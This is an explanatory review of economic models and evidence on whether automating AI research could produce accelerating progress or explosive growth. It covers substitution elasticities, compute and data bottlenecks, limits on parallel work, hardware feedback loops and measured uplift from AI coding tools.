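A lab can also reorganise its work so that it needs less of a slow human step. For example, if researchers approve every experiment by hand and machines become able to run many more, the lab could let them run all the plausible ones and have people review only the most promising results. The task model does not directly represent this change, because its list of tasks is fixed. Jones and Tonetti allow new procedures for a task, as when a tractor replaces an ox, but the task itself always remains. If labs can drop or shrink human steps, the ceiling is higher than the formula implies.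 However, running experiments that a person would have rejected uses additional computing power.

People may also keep some tasks that machines could do. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that companies might still employ human researchers because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly. A company could also want people to approve important decisions because it does not trust its systems with them. A task that people choose to keep has the same effect on the pace of research as one that machines cannot do.

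There is little direct evidence on which research tasks would be automated last. The usual candidates involve judgement. Cunningham and colleagues mention that AI systems might lack "taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices at great speed, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. These are reasonable guesses about which tasks will still need people, but not estimates of how much working time those tasks take or how long people will have to do them.

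Historical evidence is mixed on whether automation speeds up towards the end. In Jones and Tonetti's ratings, machines have taken over a fairly stable fraction of the remaining tasks in US business since 1950, with a slight slowdown after 2000. In the software industry, which is closer to AI research, the fraction rose substantially. But a language model produced the ratings, and neither series covers research tasks separately.

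Tadepalli's estimates based on task length are more relevant to AI. His main estimate, with σ at 0.61, implies that the ceiling on research output rises about tenfold each time AI systems become able to do tasks twice as long. When he includes shorter tasks in the data, it rises 2.5-fold. Either increase would matter a great deal, but both estimates depend on the assumption that longer tasks are harder. A researcher may need only a few minutes to choose between two directions for a project, yet that choice could be harder for AI than a month of programming.

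The value of σ for research is even less certain. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from a model of the whole economy and allows for values from 0 to 0.83. With 90% of tasks automated, research output could rise to at most 10 times its original level if σ is 0, and about 760,000 times if σ is 0.83. At the higher value, computing power and the difficulty of running so much work in parallel would limit research long before the human tasks did.

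Better data on individual tasks exists. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has divided its research and development work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how automated each one is, but has published only the totals. Ratings for each category, repeated over time, would show whether the human part keeps shrinking in every category or whether the same few tasks still need people.

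## Can scarce computing power, data or time hold automated researchers back?

Machines that could do every research task would still need computing power (compute), data and time, which better software does not supply. They would test ideas by training models, which takes compute. Some of the data they learn from could come only from people or the physical world. And some research steps can't start until others finish, however many researchers there are.

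Research labour could become plentiful very suddenly without a matching increase in compute. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer could run millions of automated researchers. They divide the 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that a model produces on research tasks of up to eight hours, which gives about 20 million, give or take a factor of ten. If a company with 2,000 human researchers added 20 million automated ones but kept its compute for experiments constant, each researcher would have about a ten-thousandth of the compute that each has now.

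AI researchers disagree about how much scarce computing power would hold automated research back. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewees raised possible limits on automated research in 16 interviews, mentioning compute in 11 of them and data in 5. Some interviewees regarded compute as an engineering problem that more scaling would solve, while others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth.

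### Can more researchers replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate how well research labour can make up for a lack of compute. They use the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between labour and compute instead of between tasks. With compute fixed and research fully automated, its value changes the condition for accelerating progress:

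- If σ is above 1, extra labour can replace compute, and progress accelerates if r is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, labour counts only according to its weight in research. With a weight of one third, r has to be above 3, which is why Ho and Whitfill divided their estimates by three.
- If σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research input. Progress can then accelerate only if β is negative, so that improvements get easier to find.

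Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any automation.

The ceiling can be very low. If compute's share of research spending is s, even unlimited free labour raises research input by at most a factor of s^(−σ/(1−σ)). With the 67% share from the OpenAI calculation, this limit is 1.5 if σ is 0.5 and about 5 if σ is 0.8.

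σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu estimate it from how companies responded when compute became cheaper relative to staff. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions would keep the same amount of compute per employee. One that can easily replace staff with compute would buy so much more compute that its spending on compute would grow as a share of its budget.

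The data are 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. They include headcounts, pay, rental prices for AI chips and the compute used to train each company's models. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so the two appear to replace each other easily.

Whitfill and Wu then replace raw compute as an input with experiments close to the size of a company's largest models, since these may be what companies need. As those models grew, each experiment of that size needed more compute, and its price rose faster than wages even though chips became cheaper. With this change, they estimate σ at −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour cannot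 replace large experiments at all.

Both results are based on the same spending. If the input is raw compute, companies bought far more of something that was getting cheaper, which suggests that they could substitute it for labour. If the input is large experiments, companies kept buying something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they had no substitute for it.

Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the question. The data on research compute are the weakest part. Whitfill and Wu had one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that every company could run the same number of full-size experiments in every year, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Training compute also appears on both sides of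 the regression behind that estimate, which probably explains much of its very close fit.

The first estimate uses raw compute as the input. If that were right, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not change σ, but σ falls from 2.58 to about zero. The estimate also varies with the data and method. With only the data from 2020 onwards, σ is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is consistent with values below 1. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices in another way, σ is 0.89. They describe these checks as qualitatively similar to the main result, but 0.89 is below 1, unlike the main estimate. In the version with large experiments, σ is between −0.77 and 0.13 in every check.

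### Small experiments and large models

The disagreement comes down to whether researchers can learn from small experiments what works in large models. Whitfill and Wu write the number of useful experiments as:

experiments = x × (research compute / compute of the largest training run)

The factor x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If research compute is a third of training compute, a lab has enough for a third of one full-size run. If runs a thousandth of full size are just as informative, x is 1,000 and the lab can run 333 experiments.

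Better software does not raise this number by itself. Chan and colleagues note that a more efficient algorithm saves compute in both the experiment and the final training run, so the ratio stays the same. But automated researchers might get better at extrapolating, which would raise x. If x doubled every time software quality doubled, the number of useful experiments would grow as fast as the number of researchers, and the condition would again be that r is above 1. If x stayed constant, the low ceiling would apply.

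There is good evidence that small runs can be informative. Researchers already use them to predict how well much larger models will perform, and Chan and colleagues think further research could improve these predictions. Researchers could also put more labour into choosing experiments carefully instead of running everything that seems promising. Some improvements, such as code that does the same calculation faster, hardly need large experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, found changes that cut a language model's training time by 1%.

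But predicting how a known design will perform at a larger size is easier than predicting which of several new designs will be best at that size. Whitfill and Wu note that algorithms that worked well for GPT-2 might work badly for GPT-4, a much larger model. A lab that had tested the transformer only at a thousandth of full size, where its advantage is small, might have dropped it.

Fixed hardware would make it somewhat easier to extrapolate from small experiments to large runs. The largest possible run would stay the same size, so a lab could gradually learn which small results carry over to that size, instead of facing a new scale every year. Each full-size check would still use the same large share of the lab's compute. The lab could also free chips for experiments by running fewer automated researchers, but only until it has moved all the compute it can spare.

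Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ directly. Until there are results, the historical data support either a σ above 1 or a σ near zero, and which is correct matters more than any plausible error in r. With r at 1.39, progress accelerates if σ is above 1, but millions of additional researchers would add almost nothing if σ is near zero.

### Which fields supply their own data?

Language models learned most of what they know from internet text and from examples that experts wrote. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress past 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems more capable than they are.

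Developers have partly replaced such data with practice. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the model learns from the attempts that succeeded. This works best where checking an answer takes little time and few resources, and is much easier than finding one. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can produce large numbers of problems and keep those whose answers pass the check. Practice also works well for games. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, mastered chess in four hours of training by playing against itself.

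Biology is harder, because an experiment may take weeks, cost a lot and give an unreliable result, and faster chips do not make cells grow faster. Other skills are seldom written down. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, who argues that much of the necessary knowledge exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. He imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera, narrating their work and answering an AI system's questions. Even then, he expects collecting enough data to take months, the first attempt to fail and developers to need more time to learn how to use this kind of data.

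AI research is somewhere between these cases. An automated researcher can change a training program, run it and soon see whether the model learned more from the same compute. It can't check as quickly whether a research programme was worth starting, or whether an improvement still works in the largest models. Reed counts this kind of judgement among the skills that take real experience to learn. The missing data are then the results of large experiments, so a shortage of compute also causes a shortage of data.

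Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought expects automated researchers to find ways of learning from much less data. He points out that people already do this, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while the self-driving car company Waymo needed many orders of magnitude more. However, the teenager already has some sixteen years of experience in seeing and moving. The comparison also shows only that efficient learning is possible, not how long it would take to work out how software could do it.

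Money can only partly relieve the shortage of data. According to Transformer, AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and, by some guesses, use around 20% of their compute to generate data. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI developers, says human expertise is the main constraint. To build an environment that trains models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, he needs specialists in such attacks, and there are few good ones to hire.

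A lack of data in one field need not interrupt the feedback loop in AI software, because systems could become cheaper to run and better at programming while remaining poor at biology or factory work. Ord suggests that even with unlimited compute, AI systems built with today's methods might stop improving in domains where no program can grade their answers. Automated AI researchers could therefore become more efficient very quickly without surpassing people at everything.

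### How many researchers can work at once?

In the idea production function, a λ below 1 reduces the benefit of each additional researcher but never eliminates it. If λ is 0.5, progress a hundred times faster takes 10,000 times as many researchers. A large enough workforce can therefore produce any speed of progress, which Trammell (2026) calls implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. In his example, no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

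Trammell therefore adds another quantity to the model, which he calls parallelization technology. It covers whatever lets people or machines divide up research, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. For instance, a good simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates AI agents lets one project use more of them. At any moment, researchers beyond the number this technology can support contribute nothing.

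His main result is that an r above 1 no longer guarantees accelerating progress, even with full automation. If the usable number of researchers grows at least as fast as the actual number, the standard result holds. If the usable number grows more slowly, progress may still accelerate, but at a lower rate. If it grows only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

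Limits on parallel work can make a large difference. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2, and without such a limit each doubling of software quality doubles the research workforce and takes 71% as long as the last. If each doubling raises the usable workforce by only 68%, it takes 84% as long as the last. At 41%, all doublings take equally long, so progress doesn't accelerate. Below 41%, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though r is still 2.

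Past data provide little evidence about this limit because, Trammell thinks, fields have usually been short of researchers rather than of ways to use them. An estimate of r below 1 from those data can rule out acceleration, but one above 1 cannot establish it.

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has such a limit. Some computations in a training run depend on earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but do not shorten each run. Researchers must also learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work. Machines have a large advantage in coordination, since a new copy can start with everything the others know. Trammell expects this to cause a big one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than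 one Einstein and one Bohr, although developers may learn to make AI researchers more varied than people are.

*AgentRxiv* (2025) reports a small test with automated laboratories, groups of AI agents that run experiments and write papers. One laboratory wrote 40 papers in sequence and developed a method that reached an accuracy of 78.2%. Three laboratories working in parallel wrote 120 papers and reached 79.8%. The three laboratories reached given levels of accuracy somewhat sooner, but they cost about $280 instead of $92. The final gain of 1.6 percentage points is small enough that chance may account for part of it.

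In an October 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that this pattern is general. He writes that many agents can solve a problem faster, but experiments with larger teams show quickly diminishing gains in solving harder problems. He thinks the clearest evidence points to logarithmic returns or worse. With logarithmic returns, going from 1,000 agents to a million adds only as much as going from one agent to 1,000, and another equal gain takes a billion agents. Such returns would be far too weak to sustain acceleration if every improvement also gets harder to find.

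He contrasts this with the model of Chan and colleagues, in which doubling the research workforce makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. That figure follows from their λ of 1.40, which is probably too high. But Naam's evidence would also contradict a λ of 0.5, at which a thousandfold increase in researchers makes progress 32 times as fast.

Solving one hard problem is probably not a good measure of what research teams do, though. A large lab works on thousands of problems, many of which can be worked on separately. If it has a thousand promising changes to a training program, a thousand agents can test them all at once, even though no agent is cleverer than the others. Naam accepts that output on independent jobs can scale in proportion to the number of workers, and λ depends on how much of AI research consists of such jobs. Test scores also cannot exceed 100%, so gains must shrink near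 the top even if a team's research output would keep growing.

Naam replies that searching through many small changes will not be enough, and that self-improvement will need repeated conceptual breakthroughs. If so, experiments on hard problems measure the part of research that matters most. He acknowledges that the evidence is thinner than he would like and may change. He also has to account for OpenAI's announcement that around 10,000 agents working together for 88 hours had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. He answers that the number of agents in a successful run does not show how much the additional ones contributed. Measuring their contribution would require comparing the result with those of smaller teams on the same problem.

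He also cites figures from OpenAI, where each researcher used 124 times as many tokens but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. A power law fitted to those figures would have an exponent of about 0.1. This is weak evidence about the limits of teamwork, because a lack of compute could equally have limited the number of experiments. It does suggest that more machine thinking has not automatically led to more experiments.

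Naam's results are too pessimistic for research that divides easily, and possibly too optimistic for research that needs a lot of compute, since agents working on a mathematics problem do not have to share chips for training runs. Trammell proposes a test that would be closer to the real task. Researchers would give increasingly large teams of agents a fixed period to make a small language model cheaper to train, and see at what size additional agents start to repeat one another's work. They could then improve the coordination tools and measure how much that size changes. The fixed period would help to distinguish between the losses from working in parallel (λ) and the growing difficulty of further improvements (β).

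### When each round takes time

Training runs for leading models can take three months or more. If every improvement had to wait for a new model, automated researchers could complete at most four rounds a year, no matter how quickly they thought. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much such delays would slow progress.

Developers don't have to wait for a long training run to make progress. They can keep improving an existing model through post-training, and they can adopt faster methods for running a model almost immediately. More efficient training can also shorten the run itself. An eightfold gain in efficiency could cut a three-month run to about 11 days, but the resulting model would be no better than before. To get a more capable model, a company has to use at least part of the gain for more training instead of a shorter run.

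Ord's generation time, the length of one round of improvement, depends on what is being improved. Changing the software around a model takes seconds, improving the main training run takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades. The shortest rounds could be repeated very often, but each affects only a small part of what makes AI systems good at research. Ord expects that if the model itself stays the same, an AI system that repeatedly redesigns the software around the model will quickly run out of useful changes.

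Ord suggests that if rounds cannot get shorter than some minimum, an explosion could have four phases: steady growth at a human pace, accelerating growth as AI shortens each round, steady growth at a machine pace, and a levelling off near the technology's limits. The following example shows how much depends on the minimum. Each round doubles the quality of AI software. The first takes eight months, and each later round takes half as long as the one before, down to the minimum. The example leaves out diminishing returns, so time is the only obstacle.

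| Shortest possible round | Software quality after two years (start = 1) | Yearly improvement once rounds stop getting shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Eight months (no speed-up) | 8 | 2.8-fold |
| Three months | 64 | 16-fold |
| One month | 8,192 | 4,096-fold |
| No minimum | infinite after 16 months | none, because rounds never stop getting shorter |

If a round takes at least one month, the first three rounds take 8, 4 and 2 months, and every later round takes one month. The growth rate rises for 14 months and then stays constant. At month 15 the software is 16 times as good as at the start, as it would be without the minimum. Early data on an acceleration therefore can't show how fast progress will eventually become. This is one reason Ord wants policymakers to consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

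A longer round could also bring a larger improvement. With three months between models, a large automated workforce might prepare several changes at once for the next one. Growth would then keep rising after the rounds had stopped getting shorter. But this works only if researchers can find and test the changes separately, so it is subject to the same limits on experiments and parallel work.

### Limits that cap the speed and limits that stop progress

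A shortage of experiments, the difficulty of working in parallel and long rounds of research all limit the speed of progress without stopping it. A low enough limit can still rule out an intelligence explosion. If unlimited labour can multiply research input by at most 1.5, AI progress cannot become ten times faster on fixed hardware, and the small boost would fade as improvements got harder to find. If each round of research had to take at least a month, years of progress could still happen within months.

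Automated researchers could raise some of these caps themselves. They might learn to extrapolate from smaller experiments, write better tools for coordinating their work or find ways to improve models without retraining them. But they could not increase raw compute without more chips, or make a chip finish a calculation instantly.

Other limits, such as the maximum amount of useful work that a chip can do, would end progress no matter how much time researchers had. Ord adds that AI systems might become so large and complex that further improvement stalls before they reach any optimum. In the example above, a limit at a million times the initial quality would end progress after about two and a half years if rounds can shrink to one month, and after five and a half years if they can shrink only to three months.

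Missing data can either slow research or stop it. If laboratories can collect the data, progress in biology slows to the pace of their experiments. If nobody collects them, progress stops at the level the existing data support, even while AI software keeps improving.

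## What changes if hardware and investment grow along with software?

The condition that r must exceed 1 applies to automated researchers who share a fixed stock of chips. Treating the stock as fixed is a fair approximation for a few months, but it can change enormously over several years. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, or doubling every seven months.

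Once hardware can grow, two more feedback loops join the one in software. Automated researchers can design better chips, which can then run more researchers. Machines can also raise economic output, and part of that output can pay for more machines. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These estimates are judgements backed by qualitative arguments. A simple model helps explain why the hardware loops might have better odds.

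### When output pays for more machines

The model makes three assumptions:

- Output is Y = A · K^α. A is the technology level, and K is the stock of machines, including chips, robots and factories. Doubling K multiplies output by 2^α.
- People reinvest a constant share s of output in machines, so dK/dt = sY.
- Machines do all the research, so dA/dt = A^(1−β) · K^λ.

Growth accelerates if the growth rates of technology and machines both keep rising:

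1. Technology grows at a rate of g_A = K^λ / A^β. This rate rises as long as g_A is below r · g_K.
2. Machines grow at a rate of g_K = s · A · K^(α−1). This rate rises as long as g_A is above (1−α) · g_K.
3. Both rates rise if the ratio g_A / g_K lies between 1−α and r. In the long run the ratio always settles somewhere between these two values, so growth accelerates if r > 1−α.

The condition is easier to interpret as r + α > 1. If the stock of machines grows by 1%, output immediately rises by α%, and the additional research eventually raises it by about another r%. If these two gains add up to more than 1%, the extra output is enough to build more machines than the original 1% increase.

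If α is 0, more machines raise output only through research, and r must exceed 1, as in the software-only case. If α is 1, any r above 0 is enough. There is a good argument that α would be close to 1 under full automation, because a second copy of every factory, mine and machine worker should produce as much as the first.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) derives the same condition from a slightly different model, in which research receives a share of output instead of using the stock of machines. This difference does not change the condition, because output and machines grow at the same rate on the borderline. With an r of 0.32 for the US economy, they find that growth accelerates if α is above 0.68. The condition also fits the example from Aghion, Jones and Jones in which σ is 1 and machines do half the tasks in both production and research. In that example,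 α and λ measure only the machines' contribution, so both are 0.5 and growth accelerates if β is below 1.

The low r of the US economy therefore makes acceleration slow but doesn't rule it out. The table uses λ = 1 and β = 3, so r is one third.

| α | Change in the growth rate with each doubling of output | Doublings of output until growth is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +15% | 17 |
| 0.9 | +11% | 22 |
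| 0.7 | +1.7% | 136 |
| 0.6 | −3.6% | never |

Even with α at 1, output would have to rise 100,000-fold before growth became ten times faster. An economy just above the threshold would be hard to tell apart from one with constant growth.

A sudden jump in growth could matter much more than this gradual acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how fast the economy would grow without any technological progress if it could build more workers. They assume a machine worker costs about $15,000, based on an estimate of how much computation the human brain does. If people reinvest 20% of output, growth reaches about 30% a year, which is their threshold for "explosive" growth. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude from a review of growth models that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research might not.

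The 30% figure is sensitive to its assumptions. If the brain does ten times as much computation, which is also plausible, a machine worker costs $150,000 and the same formula gives growth of only about 6%. The calculation also ignores depreciation. If machines lose 30% of their value each year, replacing them uses up the entire gain at a saving rate of 20%, and growth of 30% requires a saving rate of about 40%. Robots would add to the cost, since an advanced industrial one costs around $100,000. But the price of computing hardware has been halving about every two and a half years, so machine workers could become affordable even if they are too expensive at first.

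### When chips and software improve each other

A second example keeps the number of chips constant but lets their quality improve. The size of the machine workforce, E, is software quality, S, times chip quality, H, because doubling either doubles the number of researchers the chips can run. Machines do all the software research but only a share, a, of the chip research, meaning that doubling the machine workforce multiplies research labour on chips by 2^a.

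1. In steady growth, software improves at a rate of g_S = r_S · g_E, and chips improve at a rate of g_H = a · r_H · g_E.
2. The workforce grows at the sum of the two rates, which is (r_S + a · r_H) · g_E.
3. Growth therefore accelerates if r_S + a · r_H > 1.

The lowest direct estimate of r for AI software is 0.83, from computer chess, and r for transistor counts is 5. Growth from software alone would fade, because 0.83 is below 1. But if machines do 5% of chip research, chips add 5% of 5, or 0.25, which raises the total to 1.08. When the automated workforce grows by 10%, software then improves by about 8% and chips by about 2.5%, which together are enough to run about 11% more researchers. Machines would need to do about 3.4% of chip research to bring the total to 1. If a chip's usefulness rose only with the square root of its transistor count, r for chips would be 2.5 and the necessary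 share would be about 7%.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) generalises this to a network of any number of fields, in which research and automation in one field make research in others more productive. It adds the economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues explain that this can be tested by putting how strongly each part of the system speeds up every other part into a matrix and calculating its dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops. Growth accelerates if the eigenvalue is above 1. In the two-field example, the sum r_S + a · r_H plays the same role.

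In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The two-field example suggests why such a small share can matter. Diminishing returns to chip research are so mild that automating a little of it has a large effect.

But the example also shows that crossing the threshold isn't enough for an explosion. At a sum of 1.08, each doubling of the machine workforce speeds up growth by only about 1%. Reaching a singularity within six years takes much stronger feedback or a much faster start.

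The automated 5% of chip research also has to keep contributing as the workforce grows. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with a σ of 0.5, automating a constant 5% can raise research labour by at most 11%, however many machines there are. Further gains from automation would then require the automated share to keep rising. Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds with such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough, but how fast it is advancing in chip research remains an open question.

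### When an AI company reinvests its revenue

The economic loop can operate within a single AI company, where better models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips and data for the next models. Cunningham and colleagues note that output in their model can also mean that company's revenue. They consider it self-evident that this loop already exists, and think it could accelerate AI progress even without a large effect on national income.

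Reinvestment could matter most where a shortage of compute would otherwise stop the software loop. The estimate of r based on OpenAI's staff and compute was 0.96, with about a third of the weight on labour and two thirds on compute. In the following calculation, g_C is the growth rate of the company's compute:

1. The machine workforce grows at g_S + g_C, because both better software and more compute allow more researchers. Software therefore improves at g_S = 0.96 × [⅓(g_S + g_C) + ⅔g_C].
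2. Solving this gives g_S = 1.41 · g_C. Software progress fades if compute stays constant, but otherwise software improves faster than compute grows.
3. Effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by software quality, grows at g_S + g_C, or 2.41 · g_C.
4. Suppose that each 1% of additional effective compute brings in enough revenue to buy e% more compute. The loop accelerates if 2.41 · e is above 1, so e must be above about 0.41.

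If researchers could not substitute for compute at all, software would improve at 0.96 · g_C, and e would have to be above about 0.51. A strict compute bottleneck therefore raises the minimum e only slightly when revenue can buy more compute, whereas with fixed compute it would prevent acceleration. This result assumes that more compute allows more useful experiments. If progress depends on experiments close to the size of the largest models, and those models grow as fast as the company's compute, the number of such experiments does not rise.

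Nobody has measured e. Cunningham and colleagues note that adding the economic loops to their condition for self-sustaining acceleration requires five more estimates, including how strongly output responds to AI capabilities and how strongly capabilities respond to training compute. They focus on the model without these loops, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

### How fast can people and machines build hardware?

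Unlike better algorithms, better hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that take years, as Chan and colleagues explain. Even very capable AI systems would need time to set up supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulations. The six years in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues would allow only a few rounds of designing chips and building factories. The simulated date is therefore better evidence that the feedback could be strong than that it could happen so quickly.

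*GATE* (2025), a model from the research institute Epoch AI, combines these delays with the feedback loops. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute. The size of the largest training run mainly determines which tasks AI can do, and the remaining compute determines how many digital workers can do them. The resulting output funds further investment, which can increase both the share of work that AI does and the number of digital workers.

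*GATE* gives software and hardware separate idea production functions. In the model, better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware designs improve only chips made afterwards. If the number of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, chips more than a year old make up at most 30% of the total, so better designs spread quickly. If the number grows by only 30% a year and nobody retires old chips, those more than a year old make up 77%.

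In *GATE*, rapid expansion is also expensive. At 2025 prices, a $30,000 chip could do about 10^18 calculations a year per dollar. A large data centre also needs power, cooling and fast connections between chips. At the scale of the world economy, each additional chip costs more the faster investors try to expand, because they strain the whole supply chain. Chips wear out quickly, and their heat limits how much computing the planet can support.

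The model may still overstate how eagerly people would invest. Its basic version assumes a planner who foresees the effects of AI and chooses investment to maximise the value of present and future consumption. Users can make investment more cautious by adding uncertainty about when AI will automate more tasks, or by assuming that investors ignore the benefits of their research to others. *GATE* also leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI, which could make its projections too low, and the risk that AI developers run short of data, which could make them too high.

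Erdil and Besiroglu consider construction delays separately. They assume that actual investment lags behind planned investment, and find that this slows growth without preventing it. With a typical lag of a little over three years, an economy that would otherwise grow by 30% a year grows by about 19%. They describe the effect of delays as minor, but a lag of this length would take growth well below their own threshold. For comparison, they put China's fastest sustained growth at around 10% a year and its best single years at around 15%.

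### Land, energy and other inputs that cannot grow

People can build more chips, robots and power stations, but not more land, and natural resources are limited. If such inputs matter for production, doubling the machines less than doubles output, and α is below 1. Erdil and Besiroglu think α is probably well above their threshold of 0.68, because studies of today's economies find that doubling labour and capital nearly doubles output. They acknowledge that those studies may be a poor guide to an economy running short of other inputs.

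That weakness is serious, because α can fall as the economy grows. Suppose that fixed inputs initially contribute 5% to output, so α is 0.95, and that machines are a poor substitute for them, with a σ of 0.5. Once there are nine times as many machines, α has fallen to 0.68. If r is 0.32, growth stops accelerating at that point. Technologies that save land or energy could postpone this, but we can't tell by how much from an estimate of α in today's economy.

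The physical limits are much further away. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5% of the habitable land, and that the Earth receives roughly a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use. Building on all of the habitable land would allow output to grow about 67-fold, even if nobody learned to use land more efficiently. At 30% growth a year, that would take about 16 years. These limits would allow a period of explosive growth but end it within a couple of decades, unless efficiency improved.

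### Why some economists remain doubtful

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, and consider it unlikely that any one of them is decisive. They put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even, assuming AI becomes able to do nearly all work. Naudé and his co-authors, who examine whether AI could offset the effect of shrinking populations on growth, are more sceptical and conclude that a growth explosion is not imminent.

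People commonly doubt that AI will speed up growth because electricity, cars and computers did not do so in the United States. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that labour remained essential after these inventions, and investment still could not produce more of it. AI that could do all human work would change this. The reply is convincing for full automation, but if people must still do essential tasks, labour still limits growth and the historical comparison gives considerable reason for doubt.

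Governments could also slow the loops deliberately. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that this would last, because the economic and military rewards of AI would be so large. They cite Britain, which tried between the 1780s and 1840s to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machines. Smugglers defeated both bans. But a chip factory or a power station is much harder to hide than a blueprint is to smuggle, and a government can delay construction by withholding a permit. Regulation could therefore slow the hardware loops more easily than the spread of software.

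Finally, the growth model behind r > 1−α may be wrong. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that evidence on single products has not ruled out the older view that researchers spread across a growing number of product lines, because entrepreneurs may replace a product once it becomes too hard to improve. Under this view, if the number of product lines depends on the human population, millions of machine researchers would work on a limited range of products, and growth could accelerate more easily than r > 1−α implies. If machine workers also increase the number of product lines, the additional researchers would spread across them, and growth might not accelerate at all.

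## How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

AI companies already use their own models throughout their research. They publish three kinds of figures about this: the share of the code or research that AI does, the uplift (the factor by which AI tools raise a researcher's output), and the pace of progress (how fast a company's models improve compared with the past). AI can do a large share of the work while providing only a modest uplift, and even a large uplift may change the pace of progress only slightly.

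Most of the public figures come from Anthropic. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these estimates.

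### Why an 80% share is not a fivefold speed-up

If AI does 80% of the work, people have a fifth of it left, so one might expect them to get five times as much done. A simple example shows why the gain is much smaller:

1. A researcher spends 20 hours a week on code and 20 hours on reading, planning and interpreting results.
2. AI takes over 80% of the coding and needs no supervision. Coding now takes 4 hours, so the old week's work takes 24 hours.
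3. The uplift is 40/24, or about 1.7.
4. Research also needs compute for experiments, and AI tools do not supply any. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that the speed of research may be roughly proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same compute, an uplift of 1.7 makes research about 1.3 times as fast.

If labour has a weight of one third, as in the calculation from OpenAI's spending, research becomes only 1.2 times as fast. Time spent checking the AI's code would reduce the gain further. AI's share of the code can also rise without saving any time, because AI may write code that nobody would otherwise have written.

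### What can be inferred from eight times as much code?

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, the nonprofit that measures AI time horizons, tried to infer the uplift from the amount of code Anthropic produces. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI does not help with anything else. In the simplest model, the uplift is:

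U = M^c

M is the growth in code output, and c is the share of time that coding used to take. With M = 8 and c = 0.5, the uplift is 2.83.

This formula sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, between coding and other research work to 1. The true value is unknown, but Kwa found that it hardly matters. The table shows what an eightfold rise in code output implies at different values of σ.

| σ between coding and other work | How much faster AI makes an hour of coding | Share of time now spent on coding | Uplift |
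|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

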